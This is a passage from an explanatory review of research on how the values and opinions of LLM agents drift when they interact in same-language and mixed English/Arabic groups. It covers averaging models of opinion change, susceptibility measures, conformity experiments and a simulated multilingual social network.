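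Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied this kind of movement in groups of three agents that all used English and shared a backbone model. The agents had to diagnose a disease from its symptoms, and the study tracked the probability each agent gave to the correct answer. At least one agent rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting probability in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. With a threshold of 2 points, the figure was about 75% for all three models. Because the results depend so much on the threshold, it should be set using the variation between repeated tests.

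A third position can also lie between the starting points, which makes it much harder to recognise. If a model tends to settle at 60 whenever it discusses this dispute at length, the English-language agents will fall by 10 and the Arabic-language agents will rise by 20. The Arabic side will appear to have made two thirds of the concessions, even though neither side influenced the other. Researchers could detect this from the single-language groups, which would also settle at 60.

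### What simple averaging predicts

Before concluding that English has special influence, a researcher should ask what would happen if agents ignored language and just averaged the opinions they heard. Opinion dynamics, the study of how people's opinions change as they interact, has models for this. The review *Opinion dynamics* by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) notes that researchers often treat individual values in much the same way as opinions.

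The statistician Morris DeGroot published the basic model in 1974. Each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the current ones:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. Each agent's weights are never negative and add up to 1, and an agent can give some weight to itself. With equal weights, an Arabic-language agent at 40 and an English-language agent at 70 both move to 55.

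If three agents work in Arabic and one in English, equal averaging gives (40 + 40 + 40 + 70) ÷ 4 = 47.5. The English-language agent drops 22.5 points and the others rise only 7.5 each, so Arabic appears to dominate. With three English-language agents and one working in Arabic, the group moves to 62.5 and English appears to dominate. In both cases, the language appears dominant only because more agents use it.

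Testing groups with different proportions of English and Arabic agents can also distinguish between explanations that a single group can't. The table compares equal weighting with two alternatives. In the first, every agent gives an English message three times the weight of an Arabic one. In the second, the model always settles at 55, regardless of which agents take part.

| Arabic-language agents | English-language agents | Equal weights | English counts three times | Model settles at 55 |
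|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 47.5 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 62.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 3 | 62.5 | 67 | 55 |

A researcher who ran only the first group and got 55 could not tell whether English carried extra weight or the values were moving to a fixed end point. Running the third group would distinguish these explanations. But real agents may not respond to a majority as neatly as averaging implies. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that most of the open models it tested followed the majority less clearly than people do, so researchers have to measure the effect of group size for each model.

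The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model in 1990 to allow for stubbornness:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − sᵢ) × xᵢ(0)

The number sᵢ is the agent's susceptibility. At 1 the agent behaves as in DeGroot's model, and at 0 it keeps its initial opinion, xᵢ(0). Suppose both agents in our pair weight the two opinions equally, but the Arabic-language agent has a susceptibility of 0.8 and the English-language agent only 0.2. The Arabic-language agent moves 19.2 points, to 59.2, and the English-language agent moves 1.2 points, to 68.8, although English messages carry no extra weight. An agent that holds its position more firmly in English, perhaps because of how its developers trained it, would produce this result. It would be just as hard for a partner writing in English to move.

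These models are useful as null models for testing whether language has an effect, but they fit some agents better than others. When He and colleagues ran groups in which every agent used the same language model, DeGroot's model fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly and Mistral Large poorly. The agents discussed a fictional person called Noah, a topic chosen so that the language models would have few opinions of their own.

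On familiar topics, a model's own opinion matters more. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that agents usually reached agreement, but not where DeGroot's model predicted. The end point depended on the topic and the model's inherent bias, and hardly at all on the starting opinions. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, added that bias to the equation:

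next opinion = social weight × average of current opinions + initial weight × initial opinion + bias weight × model's default opinion

The three weights add up to 1. In groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control, the extra term reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. The initial opinion had almost no weight, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of it. In some cases, a version with no social influence made the best predictions. The estimate of the default opinion could also include the effects of the prompts and of the software that scored the messages. Brockers and colleagues found a similar pull with more direct measurements, but in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the more capable models in their sample, influence between agents was about as strong or stronger.

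In a mixed-language group, the default opinion might differ by language. A researcher can estimate each language's default from the single-language groups, then test whether giving English messages extra weight improves predictions for mixed groups not used in the estimate. Predicting new runs is a much stricter test than fitting old ones. In Pokharel and Dantu's study, a model with a hidden default for each agent fitted all three backbones best, but on new runs it was clearly better only for Llama and much worse for gpt-oss.

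Differences in wording can also be mistaken for an effect of values. Dhayalkar used each model's measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 agents, changing only how the agents phrased their opinions. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average belief in a set of statements ended at 30% when the messages were assertive and 61% when they were hedged. If a model writes more assertively in English than in Arabic, its English messages may have a different effect for that reason alone. Researchers can test this by having agents exchange messages in a fixed format, with the same degree of confidence in both languages.

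### Measuring susceptibility with ValueFlow

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) pushed some agents towards or away from a value and measured how far the others followed. Their test covers 56 values from Schwartz's survey, with ten yes-or-no questions for each. A judge model scores the answers from 0 (rejects the value) to 10 (fully endorses it).

The first of their two measures applies to one agent. The agent reads answers from five others, some of which have prompts that make them extreme supporters or opponents of a value. The researchers repeat this with different mixtures and fit a straight line:

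agent's score = β × average score of the answers it read + constant

The slope, β, is the agent's susceptibility. If β is 0.6, a 2-point rise in what the agent reads goes with a 1.2-point rise in its own answers.

| Backbone model | Average β over 56 values |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 |

β varied even more across values than across models. With Qwen3-8B, it was low for true friendship and self-discipline, and high for detachment and preserving one's public image. For three values that the researchers examined more closely, it was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.98. A mixed-language study that tested only friendship might therefore miss drift that a test of public image would detect. Giving the agent a persona with instructions to be open to others generally raised β, but by very different amounts for different values.

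Susceptibility also rose when the five answers came from agents with varied contexts, even though the average score of those answers was about the same. If messages in two languages are more varied than messages in one, agents in any mixed-language experiment may move further simply because of that variety. A single-language group with different personas would show the effect of variety alone.

The second measure, system susceptibility, follows a push through a whole network to the agents that give the final answers:

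system susceptibility = average change in the final agents' scores ÷ size of the push

For example, if the researchers push one agent from 6 towards 10 and the final agent's score changes from 6 to 7, the result is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Pushes lasted through many rounds on values with a high β but soon faded on values with a low β. An agent had more effect if its messages could reach more of the network, and less if it was also reading messages from many unaffected peers. The results were much the same in a more practical task where one agent planned a text, another drafted it and a third revised it. An instruction given only to the planner had almost its full effect on the final text.

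Dhayalkar, by contrast, found that the shape of the network explained almost none of a group's final average. The two results are compatible because the setups differed. Liu and colleagues traced one agent's influence through messages that flowed in one direction, whereas Dhayalkar's agents talked back and forth for many rounds and had time to settle. An assistant that passes its advice down a chain is closer to Liu's setup, while the siblings' two assistants are closer to Dhayalkar's.

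ValueFlow has not been used to compare languages, and system susceptibility ignores the direction of a change, so it could not show a pull towards English. But β would work well if researchers measured it for all four combinations of the agent's language and the language it reads, with English and Arabic as the two languages. If agents working in English had a low β whatever they read, that would mean they are harder to move. If English messages produced a high β in every reader, that would mean the messages are more persuasive. If β were high only when an agent working in Arabic read English, the effect would be specific to that combination. The judge would have to score both languages on the same scale, since compressing the range of Arabic scores would change the slope even if the agents behaved the same.

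## Drift that occurs when every agent speaks the same language

Agents can change one another's values, or appear to, even when they all use the same language. Researchers need to know how large these changes are before they attribute a shift in the Arabic-language assistant's advice to English. In existing experiments, the effect ranges from almost nothing to a change of verdict in most disagreements, depending on what the agents read and what the researchers count.

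None of these experiments reports agents using different languages. Atif and colleagues and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* report using only English, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* took its dilemmas from an English-language forum. The other studies in this section print English prompts or conversations but do not state whether the whole experiment was in English.

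### Values that agents never expressed

An agent can end a conversation far from its assigned values without having drifted, if it never expressed those values to begin with. Atif and colleagues gave each persona a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put tolerance and autonomy first. The personas then talked in pairs about topics such as the retirement age. Each persona had about six conversations on average and kept a summary of every one in memory. A judge model rated each persona's position in its first two conversations and over its whole history.

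| Backbone model | Failed to express assigned values at the start (strict / lenient) | Drifted later (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% / 47.5% | 1.9% / 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% / 52.5% | 3.9% / 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 67.9% / 62.9% | 6.4% / 2.4% |

Under strict scoring, a persona passed only if the judge rated it as leaning in the assigned direction. Lenient scoring also accepted a rating of "balanced". More than half of the personas failed in all three models under strict scoring, but not under lenient scoring. With either method, far more personas missed their assigned values at the start than drifted later.

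The design probably exaggerates that contrast. The "start" covers two conversations of about ten turns each, and Brockers and colleagues found that agents usually move most in the first round or two, so some of the failures may be early drift. The later rating also included those two conversations, and the judge gave both ratings in one reply, which would tend to make them similar. The prompt also described values to agents as "deeply ingrained" and slow to change. Testing agents privately before the first message would have distinguished early drift from a persona that never worked.

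Some failures may also be mistakes by the judge. On 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It agreed more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35).

The strongest predictor of failure was a persuasive communication style, which raised the odds three- to fivefold. Because the researchers assigned styles at random, the instruction to persuade is a likely cause. An experimenter who tells the siblings' assistants to argue forcefully might therefore change their values before either assistant has influenced the other. Demographic details also lowered the pass rate. In a smaller experiment with 82 personas that had none, the pass rate on the strict test was 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, compared with about 44% for each in the main experiment. For Gemma it was 39%, compared with 32%.

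The group as a whole ended up far from its assigned values. The share of personas that combined traditional and survival values was 10.3% as assigned, but at the end it was 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. These figures compare assigned positions with final ones, so most of the difference must come from personas failing to take on their assigned values at the start, rather than from collective drift. The topics may also have contributed, since several concerned pensions, unemployment benefits or farm prices, which could lead almost any persona to talk about security.

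### Groups that become more alike

A group of agents can lose some of its diversity even when no single agent changes much. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the personas of typical respondents from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The agents ran on the same backbone model and separately answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers scored the group's diversity as the average distance between pairs of agents, from 0 for identical answers to 100 for opposite extremes on every question.

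The most common answers from people in those five countries score 44.07. All 18 backbone models scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.12, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.44 and GPT-5.4 scored 25.06. Newer models were rarely the most diverse in their family.

The human figure may exaggerate differences between people because it uses each country's most common answer. Two countries that split 51–49 and 49–51 on a yes-or-no question would count as opposites. The agents' scores include random variation. When the researchers gave all five agents the Chinese persona, the group still scored between 4.57 and 15.21, depending on the model.

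Mixing backbone models increased diversity a little. Since each agent had answered alone, Xu and colleagues could combine the existing answers into all 1.89 million assignments of 18 models to five personas. The most diverse combination beat the best single-model group by 1.65 points but was still more than six points below the human reference. Some of that gain may reflect differences between the models rather than between the cultures, and some will be due to chance, because the combination was the best of 1.89 million.

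Choosing other cultures did not close the gap with people either. With three recent models, the researchers tried every set of five cultures from a list of 19, and the most diverse sets scored between 29.2 and 35.5. Adding more agents widened the gap.

The researchers then had each agent read the other four agents' answers, labelled by culture, and a note that it could take them into account before answering the question again. Diversity fell in all six models, by an average of 1.27 points after one round. Over five rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near its level after the first round, many of the other models kept losing diversity, and none returned to its starting level.

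The 1.27 points may not all be social influence, because no group answered again without seeing the others' answers. Reading four answers might also make an agent's answer less random. That would reduce the distance between agents and bring each one slightly closer to its country's typical answer, even if its underlying preferences stayed the same. The agents generally moved slightly closer to those answers after one round. Repeating the test with five Chinese personas after they had seen one another's answers would show whether random variation had shrunk.

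Lower diversity could affect decisions. In a further test, five agents each chose four of 13 public projects to fund. A group with diverse survey answers spread its votes widely, while a group with similar answers concentrated on a few projects. But the two groups also had different cultures, so diversity may not be the reason.

Diversity might also make individual agents' values more stable. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents on Llama-3.1-70B. The agents acquired values from Schwartz's list by reflecting on stories about ethical dilemmas, then chatted for 25 rounds with partners they chose themselves. The researchers checked the agents' values every five rounds. They conclude that a mixture of values made agents' values more stable, but that extreme mixtures made them less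 stable. They publish no figures for stability, so this is only a hypothesis.

The hypothesis fits the loss of diversity that Xu and colleagues observed. Their agents had to read every other agent's answer, whereas agents in the communities could choose whom to talk to. Those with a single main value clustered with others like them, and an agent that mostly talks to like-minded partners has little reason to change. The same could happen on an open platform if agents working in Arabic mainly replied to one another. However, two assistants that have to agree on one piece of advice cannot avoid each other.

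### Debates that leave most answers in place

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* found that agents seldom changed their minds, even though they exchanged full arguments rather than only answers. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 opinion questions after each agent had given its own answer and reasons. In two-agent debates, agents switched to a different option in 4.1% of turns when both ran on the same model, 5.2% when they ran on different models from one family, and 4.8% when the models came from different developers. Across debates with two or three agents, between 92.2% and 96.6% of final answers matched the first ones.

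Tone had a much larger effect on how often the agents said they agreed. Agents given friendly instructions reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group. Agents given hostile instructions did so in 10% to 19%. A researcher who judged drift from the transcript would conclude that tone had changed the agents' opinions, when it had mostly changed how politely they spoke to each other.

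Agents often had no reason to switch because they already agreed, and most replies expressed strong agreement even with neutral instructions. The study therefore included a test in which one agent was privately told to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent then disagreed openly in 76% of replies, up from 26%, but it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

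Opposing arguments somewhat lowered one model's confidence in its reasons. After an opposing argument, Qwen3.8-27B usually rated its earlier position "mostly agree" instead of "completely agree". Neutral filler text did not have this effect. Another model, Inkling, barely changed its rating after an opposing argument.

Agents seem to stick to an answer once they have stated it. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% before its own answer was in the prompt, and 93.0% at its next turn, when the answer was included. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. This is another reason to keep the private tests out of the agents' memories, since an agent that can see its earlier score may stick to it, concealing drift that would otherwise have occurred.

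When an agent strongly agreed with a partner's objection, it switched options every time in the single-developer groups and 55% of the time in the mixed groups, though there were only 16 to 20 such cases for each type of group. In one case, the partner had pointed out how people normally read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. The study suggests that such discoveries are rare when all the agents have the same information. The siblings' assistants have heard two different accounts of the dispute, so they may have more to learn from each other and may change their positions more than these agents did.

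### How the order of replies changes the result

Other debates produce far more changes. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* reports debates about 1,000 everyday dilemmas, chosen because people on the forum disagreed about them most. In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, then read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. A debate ended as soon as the models agreed, so a model could change its verdict only if the two had disagreed at first. Dividing the published number of changes by the number of first-round disagreements gives these rates:

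| Pair of models | First-round disagreements | Share in which each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 339 | Claude 83%, GPT 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 | 464 | Gemini 89%, GPT 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 470 | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its position, so most of the drift came from its partners. If it had been the only agent using English, the result would have looked like English values dominating.

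The values in the models' explanations also became more alike. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, and by 6% to 17% in debates where they never agreed. But a model that adopts its partner's verdict will cite reasons that support it, so the increased overlap does not show that the model's values changed before its verdict did.

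In the other format, the models answered one after another, and each could read the verdicts already given in that round. GPT-4.1 now conformed strongly, as did Gemini, and their verdicts depended heavily on speaking order. Claude was less affected. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, reports that the models reached consensus substantially more often when they answered in turn.

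GPT-4.1 therefore stuck to its verdict if it had given one before reading another model's, but was easily swayed if it read the other verdict first. This fits the jump in probability after a model states its answer, though the debates used different models and did not test that explanation. For the siblings, it could matter a great deal whether the Arabic-language assistant drafts its advice before or after it reads the English draft.

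Private answers can reveal changes of opinion that a debate's outcome does not show. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, put five GPT-3.5 agents with national personas into discussions about international relations. They questioned the agents privately before and after, and excluded those whose first answers did not fit their personas, which removed one source of false drift. When all five agents had started with the same opinion, 29% of the agents still gave a different one after a debate. When one agent had disagreed with the other four, it changed its answer 53% of the time.

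Some of these changes had no visible source in the conversation. After debates, 15.6% of the private answers were ones the agent had not given before and nobody had proposed. In 3% of debate messages, an agent claimed a nationality other than its own. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Why the findings seem to disagree

The main studies counted different things after giving agents different material to read.

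| Study | What an agent read | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Four bare answers, labelled by culture | Average distance within the group | Down 1.27 points after one round |
| Atif and colleagues | A partner's messages and summaries of earlier conversations | Personas whose values moved after the first two conversations | 1.9–6.4% under strict scoring |
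| *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* | A partner's full argument | Turns in which an agent changed its option | 4.1–5.2% |
| *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* | A partner's verdict and explanation | Dilemmas in which a model changed its first verdict | 0.6–41.2% when answering at the same time |

An agent that sees a bare answer learns only that someone chose it, whereas a full argument contains reasons the agent can accept or rebut. Small shifts towards the group after seeing bare answers are therefore compatible with firm positions in a debate. None of the studies compared the two kinds of message on the same questions with the same models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

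A change in a group's diversity doesn't show how much its individual members have changed. Suppose five agents score 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 for the importance of family duty, which gives an average distance of 28 between pairs. If each moves 5% of the way towards 50, the average distance falls to 26.6, a loss slightly larger than the one Xu and colleagues measured. Yet no agent has moved more than 1.5 points, and a test with five answer options might record no change. If the agents at 20 and 80 swapped scores instead, each would move 60 points, but the group's diversity would stay the same.

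Measured drift also depends on which score is used as the starting point. An agent assigned a score of 80 that scores 50 throughout a conversation has failed to express its assigned values, but it has not drifted. Comparing its final score with its assigned score would wrongly show 30 points of drift.

The rates also have different denominators. The 5% figure is a share of turns, including many in which the agents already agreed, while the 83% figure is a share of disagreements only. This cannot explain the whole gap, because agents instructed to oppose a partner disagreed often but rarely changed their answers. The models, questions and order of replies must account for some of the rest.

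### Repetition without a speaker

An agent that adopts its partner's answer may be responding to the partner, or only to the answer's presence in its prompt. Hu and Qu (2026) separated these two effects in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They asked six small open models multiple-choice questions that had correct answers, inserted some text and asked again. The text was usually six lines supporting the same wrong answer. They varied only its supposed source.

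| Text inserted before the second attempt | Share of correct answers the model abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same statement from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Similar statements from named people, in conversational language | 66.8% |
| The same statement from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

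Most of the effect remained when the six lines had no attributed speaker. Attributing the answer to ordinary people added nothing, while attributing it to an expert panel added 12.9 percentage points. Paraphrasing the lines made little difference (models abandoned 65.9% of their correct answers), but when the lines named an option that did not exist, models abandoned only 15.2%. Six unattributed statements of the correct answer also corrected 63.1% of initial mistakes.

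Repetition could have more effect than a real majority. In a separate test with two of the models, repeating one statement over six lines overturned 75% of correct answers, compared with 63% for six lines from six different speakers. A single unattributed statement overturned 92%, compared with 51% for one named speaker. If three English-language agents make the same point to one agent working in Arabic, their influence may come from repetition rather than their number or language.

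These models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and they chose an answer without writing out any reasoning. The questions were also factual. A model might be easier to move on a question of values, where no answer is wrong, or harder to move where training has given it a firm position. The percentages do not carry over to the siblings' dispute, but the control does. A researcher could put the English-language assistant's recommendation into the other assistant's prompt as plain text, with no mention of another agent:

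effect of the speaker = change after an attributed message − change after the same text with no speaker

If the two changes are equal, the assistant has responded only to the text. Its value profile has still drifted, and the siblings would still receive different advice, but not because the assistant deferred to another agent. The same comparison would help explain the loss of diversity in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where every answer came with the name of a culture.

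### Whether a shared language could mark a group

A plain label such as "Person 1" added nothing to the effect of repetition, but a label that places the speaker in a group can matter. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. With no group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the other participants as members of that group or a different one.

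| How the researchers divided the groups | Wrong answer from the model's own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours, blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The meaningless division into colours had the largest effect on trust in outsiders. The increase from 13.3% for a model's own family and the decrease from 13.3% for humans were not statistically significant.

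A single participant who gave the correct answer did not reliably help the models resist a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other group, the models followed the majority in 21.4% of trials on average across the three divisions, up from 16.7% when nobody dissented.

This experiment did not use language as a label, so its role as a group marker is an inference. An Arabic-language agent might treat the sender of an Arabic message as a member of its group and the sender of an English message as an outsider. If so, agents would partly discount messages in the other language, and a mixed-language group would converge less than a single-language group with the same initial disagreement. A lone English-language agent could strengthen the view of an Arabic-language majority by opposing it. English would gain an advantage only if English-language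 agents discounted Arabic messages more than Arabic-language agents discounted English ones.

Language may have a weaker effect than the colours did. Soffer and colleagues told the models that they belonged to a group, whereas an agent would have to treat language as a sign of membership without being told. Reasoning before answering also removed most of the group effects. It lowered the rate without labels to 6.7%, and the averages for the model's own group (8.1%) and the other group (5.6%) no longer differed significantly from that rate, though small differences remained for the colours.

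A researcher could test the inference by separating the sender's language label from the language of the text. One set of agents would read every message in Arabic, with a note saying whether the sender normally works in Arabic or English. Another set would read the same messages in Arabic or English with no note. If the note alone changed how much the agents drifted, they would be treating language as a group marker. If only the language of the text mattered, the cause would more likely be how the model processes English and Arabic.

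## What experiments with groups in different languages have found

Three experiments from 2026 put agents that used different languages into the same group. One, by Zhang and colleagues, tracked the agents' opinions in a simulated social network called MAWM. The other two measured how well mixed-language groups performed a task.

| Experiment | Languages in one group | What agents read from one another | What the researchers measured |
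|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in the Tower of Babel* | A different language for each of seven agents | Messages in their original languages | Correct answers to exam questions |
| Mohammed and colleagues | English and one of German, French or Arabic | Translated messages | Welfare and coordination in a strategy game |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two or three, depending on the case | Translated posts | Opinions after every round |

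None of the three fully matches the siblings' case. MAWM tracked opinions, but its agents read one another only in translation. The agents in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* had to deal with other languages directly, but they were answering exam questions.

### Mixed groups working on a task

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* describes a small demonstration with seven agents in professional roles, such as economist, doctor and lawyer. For each question, the agents answered separately and scored one another's answers, and the scores determined which agents went on to discuss it. The group got 75.0% of the questions right when every agent used English and 67.5% when each used a different language. The result does not show whether the agents understood the questions less well or understood one another less well.

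The scores that agents gave their peers also varied with language. Agents working in Greek and Turkish scored each other about one standard deviation lower than they scored agents working in Western European languages. Agents working in Quechua and isiZulu received much lower scores from nearly everyone. The paper calls these patterns anecdotal, and weaker answers in languages the model handles less well could explain some of them. The Greek and Turkish scores are harder to explain that way and look more like the group effects that Soffer and colleagues produced with labels.

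If peer scores do depend on language, a group's advice could move towards English-language values without any agent drifting. Suppose four assistants draft advice for the siblings, two in Arabic and two in English, and low scores eliminate both Arabic drafts. The final advice will reflect the English drafts, even though the assistants working in Arabic would still give their original advice if asked. To distinguish this from drift, a researcher would also have to test the agents whose drafts were eliminated.

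Mohammed and colleagues had better controls. They also ran their strategy game with all seven players using one language, as well as games with no messages and games with random messages. Meaningful messages raised welfare in every language, so the players could use each language well enough to cooperate. But the welfare scores are averages over all seven players, so they do not show whether the English-language players did better than the others. Even separate scores would have reflected the players' positions on the board as well as their language, because the same four countries used English in every mixed game.

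In the game, translation from German also made 323 messages more formal, turning phrases like "let's stick to the deal" into talk of mutual interest. The researchers suggest that this helped players coordinate, although the correlation between formality and conflicts (−0.25) was not statistically significant. In a discussion of values, a translator that made one side sound more formal might change how persuasive that side was without changing its arguments.

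### How the simulated social network works

The agents in MAWM play the users of a social platform. Zhang and colleagues based their personas on people who had answered the World Values Survey, using details such as age, education, occupation, religion and politics. They also gave each persona a country and a language that depended on it. Each case started with about 100 agents, all running on Llama-4-Maverick, and the researchers repeated it for a total of three runs.

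In a warm-up round, every agent introduces itself, writes a post and votes on a survey question. Each of the next 20 rounds has five steps:

1. A recommender selects up to five posts by other agents, favouring recent posts and posts similar to what the agent itself has written.
2. Translation software puts the posts into the agent's language.
3. The agent reads them and stores what it has learned in memory.
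4. It writes a new post, drawing on its most important and most recent memories.
5. It votes again by giving each possible answer a probability.

For a question about whether foreign trade raises workers' wages, the researchers turned the votes into a score:

attitude score = 0 × P(increase) + 1 × P(no difference) + 2 × P(decrease)

Lower scores mean a more favourable view of trade. An agent that gives these answers probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% would score 0.6, but the software first applies a formula that usually raises the leading answer's probability. Here it would change the probabilities to about 71%, 14% and 14%, and lower the score to 0.43. Large changes in the scores are therefore more informative than small differences between countries.

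The researchers also ran each case with agents reading only posts by agents from their own country. These runs serve as single-language controls.

### Opinions about trade and wages

Two of the three cases use the trade question. This question is about how the economy works, so the answers reflect opinions more than values. The answers can still show whether agents from different countries influence one another.

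The first case had 29 Indian, 26 Japanese and 45 American agents. The American agents' average score hardly changed, staying between 1.0 and 1.2, which is between "no difference" and "decrease". The Japanese agents settled at about 0.5 to 0.6, close to the Indian agents, and the two groups' scores appear to converge on a graph.

The Japanese agents had read almost nothing from India, however. They received very few foreign posts from the start and practically none by round 10. When the researchers ran the Japanese agents with no foreign posts, the agents' scores followed nearly the same path. Without this control, the change would have looked like Indian influence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Japan was not really assimilated. Its agents already had a fairly favourable view of trade, and a small drift among themselves brought their scores near India's.

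To measure how isolated each country was, the researchers used an index from sociology:

isolation = (domestic share of posts read − country's share of all posts shown) ÷ (1 − country's share of all posts shown)

The index is 0 when agents read domestic posts in proportion to their availability and 1 when they read only domestic posts. If 26% of all the posts shown to agents came from Japan, but 90% of the posts shown to Japanese agents did, Japan's index would be (0.90 − 0.26) ÷ 0.74, or 0.86. Japan had the highest index in its case from the beginning, and every country became more isolated over the rounds.

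The American agents' stability is also less certain than it looks. Their average stayed within a 0.2-point range, but the standard deviation between the three runs was 0.10, which could hide a small shift in either direction.

The second case, with 33 Brazilian, 38 Peruvian and 28 South Korean agents, gives clearer evidence of influence. The South Korean agents began at about 0.8 and fell to about 0.3, while the Brazilian and Peruvian agents settled at about 0.4 within five rounds. Results varied little across the three runs, with standard deviations between 0.013 and 0.024.

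In this experiment, Brazilian and Peruvian posts made up 73.3% of what the South Korean agents read in the first round, but only 3.5% by round 8 and none after round 12. The researchers traced some chains in which a South Korean agent read a foreign post and then wrote a post that other South Korean agents read. They selected the chains in which both the first reader and its audience changed their votes. These chains show how influence could have spread, but not how often it did.

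South Korea's final position is still puzzling, because its agents ended up more favourable to trade than the agents from the countries that had apparently influenced them. Averaging the countries' scores could not produce that result. The recommender may have shown the South Korean agents posts by the most enthusiastic Brazilians and Peruvians. Or the South Korean agents may have kept becoming more favourable to trade once they were reading only one another's posts. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

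The South Korean agents may also have moved more than the Peruvian ones because Peruvian agents are hard to persuade on this question. In another test, each country had a news agent that wrote in the local language and argued either that trade raised wages or that it lowered them. In Peru, either argument shifted opinion by only about 5% of the greatest possible shift. The South Korean agents could therefore have moved more even if posts from Peru were not unusually persuasive.

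### A Dutch view of marriage in Zimbabwe

The third case is closer to the siblings' dispute. Agents rate the statement that a girl should honour her family's wishes about marriage even if she does not want to marry, from 0 (strongly agree) to 3 (strongly disagree). On their own, 100 Zimbabwean agents averaged between 1.5 and 1.7, about halfway between "agree" and "disagree".

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change the Zimbabwean agents' opinions. In one set of runs, they added 50 Dutch users who strongly disagreed with the statement, and in the other, they added five Dutch news agents with the same view. The news agents moved the Zimbabwean agents noticeably further towards disagreement than the Dutch users did.

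Dutch users wrote less than 2% of the posts that Zimbabwean agents saw, while news made up at least a fifth, because the recommender had to include at least one news post in every agent's list of up to five. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond more to a source they see more often, but it cannot show that they trust news more than they trust other users. News agents also tended to repeat their earlier posts, and Hu and Qu found that repetition can change a model's answer even when the text has no speaker.

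Non-Dutch news also caused shifts. In the test with local news agents, Zimbabwe reacted most strongly of any country to the opposing version. There, a single local news agent that strongly disagreed with the statement produced 51% of the greatest possible shift.

The paper describes the influence as one-way, because the Dutch users kept their opinions despite sharing the platform with 100 Zimbabweans who disagreed. But its analysis of who read whom found that very few posts passed between the two countries, and most of those went from the Netherlands to Zimbabwe. The Dutch users may have kept their opinions because they rarely read the Zimbabweans' posts.

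### Why the cases do not settle the question of English

The languages assigned to the agents make these results harder to interpret. Indian and Zimbabwean agents worked in English, although most people in both countries have a first language other than English.

| Agents that moved | Their language | Whose position they approached | Language of those agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | Indian users | English |
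| South Korean | Korean | Brazilian and Peruvian users | Portuguese and Spanish |
| Zimbabwean | English | Dutch news agents | Dutch |

One group appeared to move towards agents working in English, one appeared to move even though no agents worked in English, and one worked in English but appeared to move towards Dutch. None of these movements isolates the effect of language, so they are not clear evidence against a general pull towards English.

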